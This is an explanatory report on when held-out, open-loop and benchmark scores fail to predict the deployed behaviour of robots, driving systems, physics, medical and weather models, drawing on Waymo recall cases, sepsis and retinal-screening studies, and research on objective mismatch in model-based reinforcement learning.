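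Suppose the parcel robot needs a grip force of 10 newtons per kilogram. Its software gets each parcel's weight w, in kilograms, from the shipping record and its length ℓ, in decimetres, from the camera. The warehouse has so far handled one kind of product, for which ℓ always equals w. Model A computes the force as 10w and model B as 10ℓ. Both give the right force for every recorded parcel, including the held-out ones. Then a customer starts sending books, and one parcel weighs 4 kilograms but is only 2 decimetres long. Model A computes the required 40 newtons, but model B computes only 20, so the robot drops the parcel when it uses model B.

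More parcels of the old kind would not reveal the difference between the two formulas, however many were added. Any weighted average of the two fits the data equally well, and which one training produces may depend on the random values it starts from. Adding parameters doesn't help either, because a larger model can still learn formula B.

More data can help if it is more varied. A larger training set may include a few small, heavy parcels, which model B gets wrong. Training then favors model A, and a large enough held-out set can reveal the difference between the two. "Scale" can mean adding data from new customers, which may fix the problem, or adding parameters or more parcels from the same customer, which probably won't.

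D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on some kinds of damaged images, such as pixelated ones. Models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs likewise varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

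*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from driving. Li and colleagues (2024) tested a small network on nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings. The network received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic, yet it matched the best open-loop results. On most recordings, predicting that the car will continue roughly as before is accurate, so a high score on such a test can't show whether a model uses any information about pedestrians.

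### Larger physics models

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether larger models handle shifted conditions better. Each model receives five frames of a simulated process, such as a spreading wave or two reacting chemicals, and predicts the frames that follow. The benchmark covers five architectures, each in four versions: one trained from scratch and three pre-trained, labelled small, medium and large. Combining these with eight kinds of dynamics, three mixtures of training data, 25 test regimes and five prediction horizons gives 60,000 measurements.

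The 25 regimes form a five-by-five grid. One axis is the complexity of the starting state, for instance one to five blobs of a chemical. The other is the time between frames, which the researchers varied by keeping every frame of a simulation, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. Training covered only three cells: simple states with short time steps, medium states with medium steps, and complex states with long steps. In seven of the eight processes, the equations are the same in every cell, so a model that had learned the physics and could infer the time step from the first five frames should do well across the whole grid. The exception is Kolmogorov flow, a fluid driven by a wavelike force, where the researchers varied the complexity by changing the force.

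Larger models were often better, but not reliably. The large version had the lowest error in 23 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dynamics, and error fell at each step from small to medium to large in 18 of the 40. A quarter of the medium and large results were worse than those of the small model. The median reduction in error from small to large across the 40 combinations was only 7% or 8%.

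One architecture, MORPH, accounts for nine of the 20 results in which a larger model did worse. Without MORPH, the share of such results falls from 25% to 17%. Another architecture, Poseidon, had the largest reversals. Its medium and large versions had more than two and a half times the small version's error on the Fisher–KPP equation, which models a spreading population. Most models found this equation the easiest under familiar conditions, with a typical error of about 1%, so the large relative increase may matter less than it seems.

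The comparison between familiar and shifted conditions is more relevant to an evaluation contract. Chu and colleagues divided each model's error in a shifted regime by its error in the three familiar ones. When the time step was outside the training range, this ratio averaged 4.22 for small models and 6.28 for large ones. The ratio can be higher for a large model even if that model is more accurate in both conditions. Suppose a small model's error is 0.10 in familiar conditions and 0.42 in shifted ones, while a large model's errors are 0.06 and 0.38. The ratio rises from 4.2 to 6.3 because the large model's error is 40% lower in familiar conditions but only about 10% lower in shifted ones. A buyer who sees only the familiar score will therefore overestimate the large model's benefit in shifted conditions.

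Changing the training data had a similar effect. With the total amount held constant, a mixture with more complex examples lowered the average error from 0.240 to 0.224 in familiar regimes and from 0.436 to 0.424 in regimes with unfamiliar time steps. The ratio still rose, from 4.33 to 4.98. Pre-training was no more dependable, increasing the error of medium-sized models in 37.5% of the combinations.

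The averages hide large differences between processes. The median ratio for unfamiliar time steps was only 1.9, but a few processes with very high ratios raised the average to 4.8. For waves, the error was around nine times as large as on familiar time steps.

A proxy can also predict one aspect of performance but not another. Across 160 pairs of model and process, the error in the first predicted frame had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the average error over ten frames, but its correlation with how fast the error grew was only 0.04. DPOT had the lowest first-frame error of the architectures and Poseidon the highest, yet DPOT's errors grew about twice as fast. A user who needs forecasts far beyond ten frames might learn little from the first-frame error.

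These results are limited evidence about scale. Chu and colleagues label the sizes only as small, medium and large, so the steps between sizes may differ between architectures. They compute confidence intervals by resampling the test cases, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Some of the apparent harm from scaling may therefore be the kind of variation between random seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found.

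### Ranking different driving systems

Waymo's researchers varied the scale of one design, but a buyer usually has to compare systems from different developers. Wang and colleagues studied this kind of comparison using published results for 15 driving systems on two benchmarks. Eight of the systems had complete results on both.

The open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a planned path of four seconds against recorded traffic. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. The score is

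NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12,

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply the rest, a crash brings the score for that path to zero.

Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, tests a system on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles react to it. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle.

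| System | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The two orders agree well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Only three of the 28 pairs of systems swap places. SafeDrive falls behind VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, and DriveSuprim falls behind SparseDriveV2.

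But all three reversals are among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, so NAVSIM puts three of the ten pairs in that group in the wrong order, and the rank correlation drops to 0.60. The benchmark reliably separates weak systems from strong ones but is much less reliable for choosing between strong ones, which is what a buyer would want it for. The results for robot policies in *WorldToken* and *LIBERO-MOR* showed the same pattern.

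Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution. It has the best collision and drivable-area scores of the eight systems, and they argue that Bench2Drive penalised it for driving too slowly. Their data don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either system that overtook it, and the driving scores in the table follow a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the score. Chance is another possible explanation, since a system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs and most of the published scores come from a single run. The gaps in the three reversals are 6 to 9 points.

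The same paper gives a much worse result for an older open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, which had almost no relation to the driving score among seven systems. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the numbers in their table give −0.14. A good proxy would have a correlation close to −1, since a smaller distance should go with a higher driving score. The choice of open-loop measure therefore matters a great deal. Eight systems are too few to find the best measure, though, because several simpler formulas, including DAC × EP, have exactly the same correlation of 0.90 as the full NAVSIM score.

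In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues list reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Besides the growth of errors and the penalties for valid alternatives, they mention that open-loop tests usually leave out how other road users react. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking, and on how the simulator models the vehicle. Two systems that plan the same paths could therefore get different driving scores.

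Even a perfect prediction of a model's Bench2Drive score would not show how well the model drives on real roads. The benchmark's traffic scenarios are configured by hand and can differ from real traffic, as Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveE2E*. Their alternative recreates 15 intersections in Beijing and replays 800 recorded scenes inside CARLA. The scenes are more realistic, but the other vehicles no longer react to the tested car. Testers have to establish separately how closely simulated trials match real ones.

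### Do these results conflict?

Wang and colleagues write that the relation Waymo found between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures does not hold across architectures. The Waymo researchers trained only one architecture, so their study can't show this. The Waymo researchers do suggest that earlier comparisons found little agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results because the systems compared differed in architecture, size and training objective at once, and any of these could affect the two results differently.

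A proxy can work within each family of models and still fail between families, as two invented families of driving models show.

| Model | Open-loop error | Failures per 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 1.0 | 80 |
| Family A, large | 0.8 | 60 |
| Family B, small | 0.9 | 100 |
| Family B, large | 0.7 | 75 |

In both families, the larger model has a lower open-loop error and fewer failures. Yet B's large model, which has the lowest error, fails more often than A's large model. Perhaps family B imitates ordinary driving closely but recovers badly from its own mistakes. A developer who only scales up family B would find open-loop error a dependable guide and have no reason to suspect a problem.

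The correlation between families can also overstate how well held-out results predict performance in use. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that studies of existing models often confuse the effect of one change with general progress over time. UniAD, from 2023, came last on both driving benchmarks, while SparseDriveV2, from 2026, came first on one and second on the other. Newer systems probably have better components of every kind, which would raise both scores and produce a high correlation even if the open-loop score were little help in comparing two systems from the same year.

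The physics benchmark shows that staying within one model family isn't enough either. Its small, medium and large models share an architecture, but their scores improved faster in familiar conditions than under shift. This is compatible with Waymo's results, because that study let the models' actions affect what they faced next but didn't test them in unfamiliar conditions. Scale has made held-out scores a good guide in one controlled case, where the design, training data and conditions stayed the same. There is little reason to expect this when any of these changes, and developers who scale up often change several at once.

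The training objective can add a further gap, since a model may improve at prediction without improving the decisions that depend on it.

### Contracts that rest on smaller models

The warehouse might have checked its proxy on small policies by fitting a curve that relates their open-loop errors to their failure rates on the real arm. When the developer delivers a policy with ten times the parameters, the warehouse can use the curve to predict the new policy's failure rate without new trials. The contract has to state when the warehouse may rely on that prediction.

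According to König and colleagues, researchers can't tell from small models alone whether a result carries over to a larger scale or a different training method, and have to check with experiments at the larger scale. Their evidence comes mostly from language models, where predictions from small models have sometimes worked very well. The developers of one language model with 67 billion parameters accurately predicted its performance from models that used a thousandth of the compute. But several studies found that such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. The successful predictions were also mostly of pre-training loss, which tends to change smoothly with scale, whereas a failure rate may not.

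The contract should therefore name the family of models for which the proxy counts as evidence: the architecture, the sources and mix of training data, the training method and the range of sizes. It should also fix the run-time settings, because the same network can perform differently depending on how much computation it uses for each prediction. In the Waymo study, smaller models that generated more candidate paths could match larger ones up to a point. If any of these conditions changed, the developer would have to check the proxy again. Robot developers often change the training data when they increase the number of parameters, and the physics results suggest that either change can alter the relation between performance under familiar conditions and performance under shifted ones.

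The developer could guard against underspecification by training two or three copies of the policy with different random seeds and running them all on a few deliberately unusual parcels. Large disagreements would show that the held-out score doesn't determine important behaviour, though the copies could all agree and still be wrong. For driving, Guan and colleagues recommend combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

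The new policy also needs its own trials, with the prediction recorded beforehand. Suppose the curve predicts that the policy will drop 3% of parcels, and the warehouse runs 500 real picks. If the prediction is right, there is about a 95% chance of between 8 and 22 drops. The contract could allow the warehouse to keep using the curve if the count falls in this range, and require a new calibration if it doesn't.

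A check of this size would usually detect a serious failure of the proxy but miss a modest one. If the true drop rate were 6%, the policy would fail the check more than nine times out of ten. If it were 4%, a third higher than predicted, the policy would still pass about 70% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 2,500 picks.

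## Where did good test results fail to predict behaviour after deployment?

Recordings, simulators and altered benchmarks can suggest how a model might fail after deployment, but only deployment shows whether it does. *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* (Ando, 2026) distinguishes capability evidence, which benchmarks provide, from deployment evidence, which shows whether a system stays valid and safe when its site, assumptions or model changes.

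We can learn about testing from a failure in use only if we know what result the developer announced beforehand, what happened afterwards, and what caused the difference. Few public cases meet all three conditions. In the two driving cases below, the company announced its results in words, without a failure rate, so they meet the first condition only weakly. Two older cases from medicine have better numbers. In a fifth case, hurricane forecasting, performance in use largely matched the test results.

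### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The system then sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it past the bus. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

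Waymo's researchers had found regular gains from scale in predicting other road users' behaviour. The filing doesn't state whether the new method used a larger or more accurate model. Either way, a prediction score alone could have missed this fault, because it appeared only when the planning software acted on the predictions.

Waymo reported "successful validation" of its software fix, which is the relevant test result in this case. It installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, but did not report the number of trials or the failure rate. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall in December, it called the fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts.

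The school district in Austin counted five more violations between 5 November, when Waymo announced the updates in a letter, and 20 November, although some of the cars involved may not have received the fix yet. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a further test in early December. The district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January 2026 the district's total was 24.

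In one of the January incidents, a car failed after it had stopped correctly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then sent a question to a person who advises the cars remotely: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The remote assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

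The fix changed how the software weighed holding up traffic against waiting for a bus, but it could not prevent a wrong answer from a person. The parking-lot trial may not have covered such errors either, since Waymo described its work with the district as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which would help the cars recognise buses. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and one incident can't explain the others. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

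Waymo had also defended its record with a different score, telling FOX 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. That may well be true, but none of the violations covered by the recall caused a collision, so they would not change this score however often they happened.

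### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public on 12 November 2025. In its announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), it cited "comprehensive testing" and millions of freeway miles with employees and guests on board, but it published no score. The cars used the same software and sensors as in cities and went through extra tests on closed courses and in simulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

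At a press event before Waymo launched on freeways, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different there, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

The failures that followed came in three rounds, the first two of which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

- In April 2026, on six occasions, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures and its response to them.
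- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume service on 25 June.
- On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, one day short of a year after the launch. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

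Waymo attributed the spring failures to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. A car needs better perception if it doesn't recognise a row of cones, but a different rule for choosing between dangers if it recognises the cones and drives between them anyway. The filing doesn't include a count of events for each fault.

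Each repair also seems to have addressed mainly the specific failure before it. Better information about planned closures would have helped in April but did little for cars that drove between cones in May. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the patrol vehicles in November were slowing traffic on an open road, that improvement may not have applied. This is a guess, because neither Waymo nor the regulator gave a technical cause in their statements that month.

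Millions of test miles probably failed to expose the problem partly because closures are rare and affect many cars at once. Five of the six April events happened on one day, and all seven May events happened on another. Because the cars share their software, if one car mishandles a closure, the next to arrive probably will too. The useful sample size is therefore the number of different closures the fleet has met, which could be small even after millions of miles.

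Crash statistics gave no warning either. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. That rate does not include encounters in which a construction worker avoids a collision by stepping out of the way.

### Two precedents from medicine

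Researchers measured both of the following systems before and after deployment, which makes them useful here. However, neither controlled anything physical, and both are older than today's foundation models.

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sells a score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold used in the study, the score missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

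A later study from the same university helps to explain the gap. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The score apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. A test that includes predictions made after doctors suspect an infection measures the score's agreement with them rather than its ability to give the earlier warning that hospitals buy it for.

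Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease failed for a different reason. *Deep Learning versus Human Graders for Classifying Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2019) tested it on 25,326 retinal photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. The system found 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders.

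*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that when nurses in Thai clinics began to use the system, it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor in quality. Darkness widens the pupil and makes a better photograph, but only two of the 11 clinics had a room that staff could darken. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. The original test was right about what it measured, and in a later trial in Thai clinics the system's accuracy was about 95%. But the original test had left out poor-quality photographs, so its score didn't predict how many patients would leave the clinic with an answer.

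### Record heat, a disputed failure

AI weather models seem to be another such case. Many have lower average errors than physics-based forecasts, but in several studies they were worse at predicting extremes. Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded from a global evaluation that AI models underestimate how often heat records are broken and by how much.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) rejects that conclusion and argues that the earlier studies compared forecasts with different aims. Many AI models are trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas a single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome.

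Which of two forecasts looks better can depend on how they are scored. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. The best forecast by squared error is 39 degrees, which never predicts a record. A single physics run gives 36 or 42 with equal probability, so it predicts a record on half of the days when one occurs and gives a false alarm on half of the other days. Its average squared error is 18, twice that of the 39-degree forecast.

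To avoid this, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together express how likely each outcome is. They compared ensembles from two AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for all land areas in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2.

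A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble removes much of that difference. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, but the AI models still did better on scores that penalise both missed records and false alarms. The evidence covers one year and no wind extremes, and the results for the highest temperatures were weaker when the researchers checked them against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Still, the claim that AI models fail on record heat now looks too broad. It applies more to models that predict averages than to those that predict probabilities.

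The problem still matters to forecasting services because some of them run models trained to minimise squared error, including ECMWF's AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AI models predict fewer high-intensity rainfall events than the physics-based model, but are more accurate when those events occur. In the case studies of *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), AIFS forecasts for 10 to 15 days ahead had a 41.5% lower error than a forecast of typical seasonal temperatures, but the models did not consistently predict major heat extremes.

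None of this shows a failure after deployment. Zhang et al. and Wessel et al. scored past forecasts and did not measure what happened when a weather service acted on the models' output.

### Hurricane forecasts, where use mostly confirmed the tests

In June 2025, before most of that year's hurricane season, Google DeepMind published test results for a new AI model in *How We're Supporting Better Tropical Cyclone Prediction with AI*. For storms in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of ECMWF's ensemble. The company also reported that the model's average error for intensity (maximum wind speed) was lower than that of the US government's regional hurricane model.

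The US National Hurricane Center used AI-based models in its live forecasting for the first time that season. It had already tested the tools with its partners, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. After the season, the center scores every official forecast against the storm's reconstructed path. It compares models only on forecasts for which all of them were available.

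The center's annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. In the Atlantic, the DeepMind model's track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, they beat the official forecasts and every consensus aid (a weighted or plain average of several models) from 48 to 120 hours. The official track forecasts there were hard to beat because they set accuracy records that year. NOAA, the center's parent agency, ranked the model first for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm.

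The size of the advantage was less consistent. In the Atlantic, ECMWF's main physics-based model was about as skilful as DeepMind's at four and five days. The 140 km figure refers to ECMWF's ensemble, so this result doesn't strictly contradict it, but DeepMind's model did not have a similar lead over every European forecast. The intensity claim held up in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific the regional hurricane models were better from 60 hours onwards.

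One season is also limited evidence. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the DeepMind model was not yet available. Successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the comparison contains far fewer independent results than forecasts. The official forecasters could also consult the model, so some of their accuracy may come from it. In 2026, up to 6 September, the model's intensity errors were about the same as the official forecast's, and a consensus aid did better than both, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

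Several features of track forecasting make test results likely to predict later performance. The test and the later check measured the same quantity, the distance between the predicted and actual positions. A forecast has no effect on where the storm goes. The storms were also of broadly the same kind in both periods and occurred in the same two ocean basins. A robotaxi company has none of these advantages when it starts operating on a new kind of road.

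### Sorting the causes

| Cause | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Missing conditions | Unusual freeway closures; retinal photographs too poor to grade |
| Wrong outcome measured | Sepsis predictions made after doctors had become suspicious; crash counts that ignore illegal passes |
| Feedback from the model's own actions | A robotaxi's own stop, which made the software treat it as an obstruction |
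| Changed equipment or users | A new prediction method in the August release; a remote assistant's wrong answer; clinics without dark rooms |

Most cases have more than one cause. For example, the August school-bus fault happened only when a component had been changed and the car had already stopped. An open-loop test would probably have missed it if it used recordings of human drivers, who waited until the bus moved.

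A clearer example of feedback comes from chemistry, though the models there are used in research and not in the field. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model that predicts the forces on atoms from their positions. Simulation software uses those forces to move the atoms, then runs the model again on the new positions, often millions of times. In *Forces Are Not Enough*, Fu and colleagues (2022) found that models with low force errors on held-out data could still produce unstable simulations. Small errors build up from one step to the next, as they do for the parcel robot.

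Of these causes, missing conditions are the one larger models could most plausibly remove, provided the models are also trained on more varied data. A fleet that has recorded thousands of different road closures should recognise the next one more often. Adding parameters alone can't supply closures that nobody recorded. Because of underspecification, even a model with an excellent held-out score may also rely on the wrong features of a closure.

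In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A better water detector would not have fixed this fault, because the system had already detected the water. Waymo had published no test result for this situation, so the incident can't show that a good test result failed to predict the car's behaviour. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the cars may drive, to keep them away from roads likely to flood.

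When a test measures the wrong outcome, a larger model may make matters worse. A larger sepsis model trained on the same records would probably get better at detecting when doctors already suspect sepsis. Its AUC over the whole stay would rise, but the hospital might still get no earlier warning. Changing the target or the scoring would fix this and cost much less than a larger model.

The effect on feedback is harder to predict. A more accurate model makes smaller errors at each step, so it should take longer to drift into unfamiliar states. But it may handle those states no better once it reaches them. The results for larger physics models suggested this, since their accuracy improved less under shifted conditions than under familiar ones. Training the model on the consequences of its own actions addresses the cause more directly.

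Making a model larger can help least when the equipment or users change. A larger model might tolerate darker photographs, and a better driving model might have recognised the bus in Austin without asking anyone. But if the system asked fewer questions, people would have fewer chances to correct it. Installing a larger model also changes the equipment that the rest of the system has to work with. The feature that protected priority vehicles caused no such trouble until Waymo changed the predictions fed into it.

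### Which failures become public

These cases can't show how often tests mislead developers, because some failures are much more likely to be noticed than others. Austin's school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. A district without cameras might have had just as many violations and reported none. The federal investigation began after NHTSA's staff found a media report of a single incident, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Video of the November encounter with the highway patrol circulated widely on social media. The public wouldn't see a parcel robot crushing boxes inside a warehouse.

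All the driving cases come from Waymo, but this doesn't mean that its cars are worse than other companies' cars. In September, Waymo (2026) put its total at 270 million autonomous miles, so it has had many chances to fail in public, and its recall filings describe the causes of failures in a form that outsiders can examine. A company with a small fleet, or one that keeps safety drivers in its cars, may have worse software but fewer publicly known failures.

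Successful predictions are even harder to find than failed ones, because when a release behaves as well as the company's validation predicted, nobody opens an inquiry and the validation stays in a company file. These missing successes probably make tests look less reliable than they are. But the public record can also omit failures that no one noticed or had to report, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

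Vague claims also make it hard for outsiders to judge how well tests predicted behaviour. DeepMind published a distance before the season, so outsiders can tell that its track forecasts largely held up and that their lead over European forecasts was smaller than some users might have expected. A claim of "successful validation" can't be checked in the same way. Waymo never published what its tests predicted, so nobody outside the company can say how wrong they were. If it had predicted at most one illegal pass in every 10,000 encounters with stopped buses, outsiders could have checked that against the district's 24 violations, given a count of encounters.

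## How can a test be tied to the decision it serves?

The sepsis score's tests and Waymo's crash rate both measured the wrong outcomes, so either could improve without helping anyone decide whether to rely on the system. Decision-linked evaluation tries to fix this by scoring a model on the quality or cost of the decisions that people or machines make with it.

### Better predictions, worse control

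Researchers have studied this problem for years in model-based reinforcement learning, where software learns a dynamics model that predicts the environment's next state from its current state and an action. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, a number that measures success at the task.

The developer trains the dynamics model to predict accurately but wants the planner that uses it to earn a high reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) call the gap between these two aims objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 dynamics models for a simulated cart that balances a pole, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. They compared each model's log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives a high probability to the states that followed, with the reward a planner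 earned using the model.

On recordings of expert control, more accurate models generally led to higher reward. The relation weakened as the recordings covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear trend when they covered the whole range. This is probably because a controller that balances the pole well never visits most of those states, so accuracy there doesn't help it. Accuracy and reward also peaked at different points in training. In one cart experiment, the validation error was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the training data, but the reward had already peaked, so choosing the version with the lowest error would have given a worse controller.

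The researchers then looked for a model that predicts well but controls badly. They took a cart model with a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They used a search algorithm to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on validation data fell. The reward dropped to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. With the altered model, the planner made much the same movements as before, except around one moment when a small change in the predictions had a large effect on the outcome.

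Since this was a deliberate attack, it shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The tasks were also simple and the networks small, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that a learning algorithm may seek out the few states in which an accurate model is wrong. It may also never run into the errors of an inaccurate model, so a poor predictor is sometimes good enough.

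As a simple remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples that lay closer to the path of an expert controller. This helped when there was little training data, but the controller did worse when the data came only from states very close to the expert's path, because the model could not handle small departures from it. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews many other remedies and describes the best way to learn the model as still unresolved.

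### Errors that don't matter

A test tied to a decision must distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. The value-equivalence principle, which Yu and colleagues' decision contract draws on, gives a precise way to do this in reinforcement learning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

A value function V assigns each state a number for how good it is to be there. To estimate how good a policy π is from a state s, a planner looks one step ahead with a calculation known as the Bellman update:

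(TV)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, p is the probability of each next state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose that after a certain grasp, a parcel lands on the left half of the belt 45% of the time, on the right half 45% of the time, and on the floor 10% of the time. A world model predicts a 90% chance of the left half and a 10% chance of the floor, which is badly wrong about where the parcel lands. But if a parcel anywhere on the belt is worth 1 and a dropped parcel 0, the grasp has a value of 0.9 both in reality and under the model (ignoring discounting), so the error can't mislead the planner. Then the warehouse installs a scanner that reads only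 the left half of the belt, so a parcel on the right is now worth 0. The true value of the grasp falls to 0.45, but its value under the model is still 0.9.

Grimm and colleagues showed that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models in this way until only a perfect model of the environment remains. Before that point, an equivalent model can leave out many details. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites an earlier finding that models trained for value equivalence can outperform those trained in the usual way under the same capacity limits. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) argues that a practical algorithm may benefit from leaving out details that don't affect its task.

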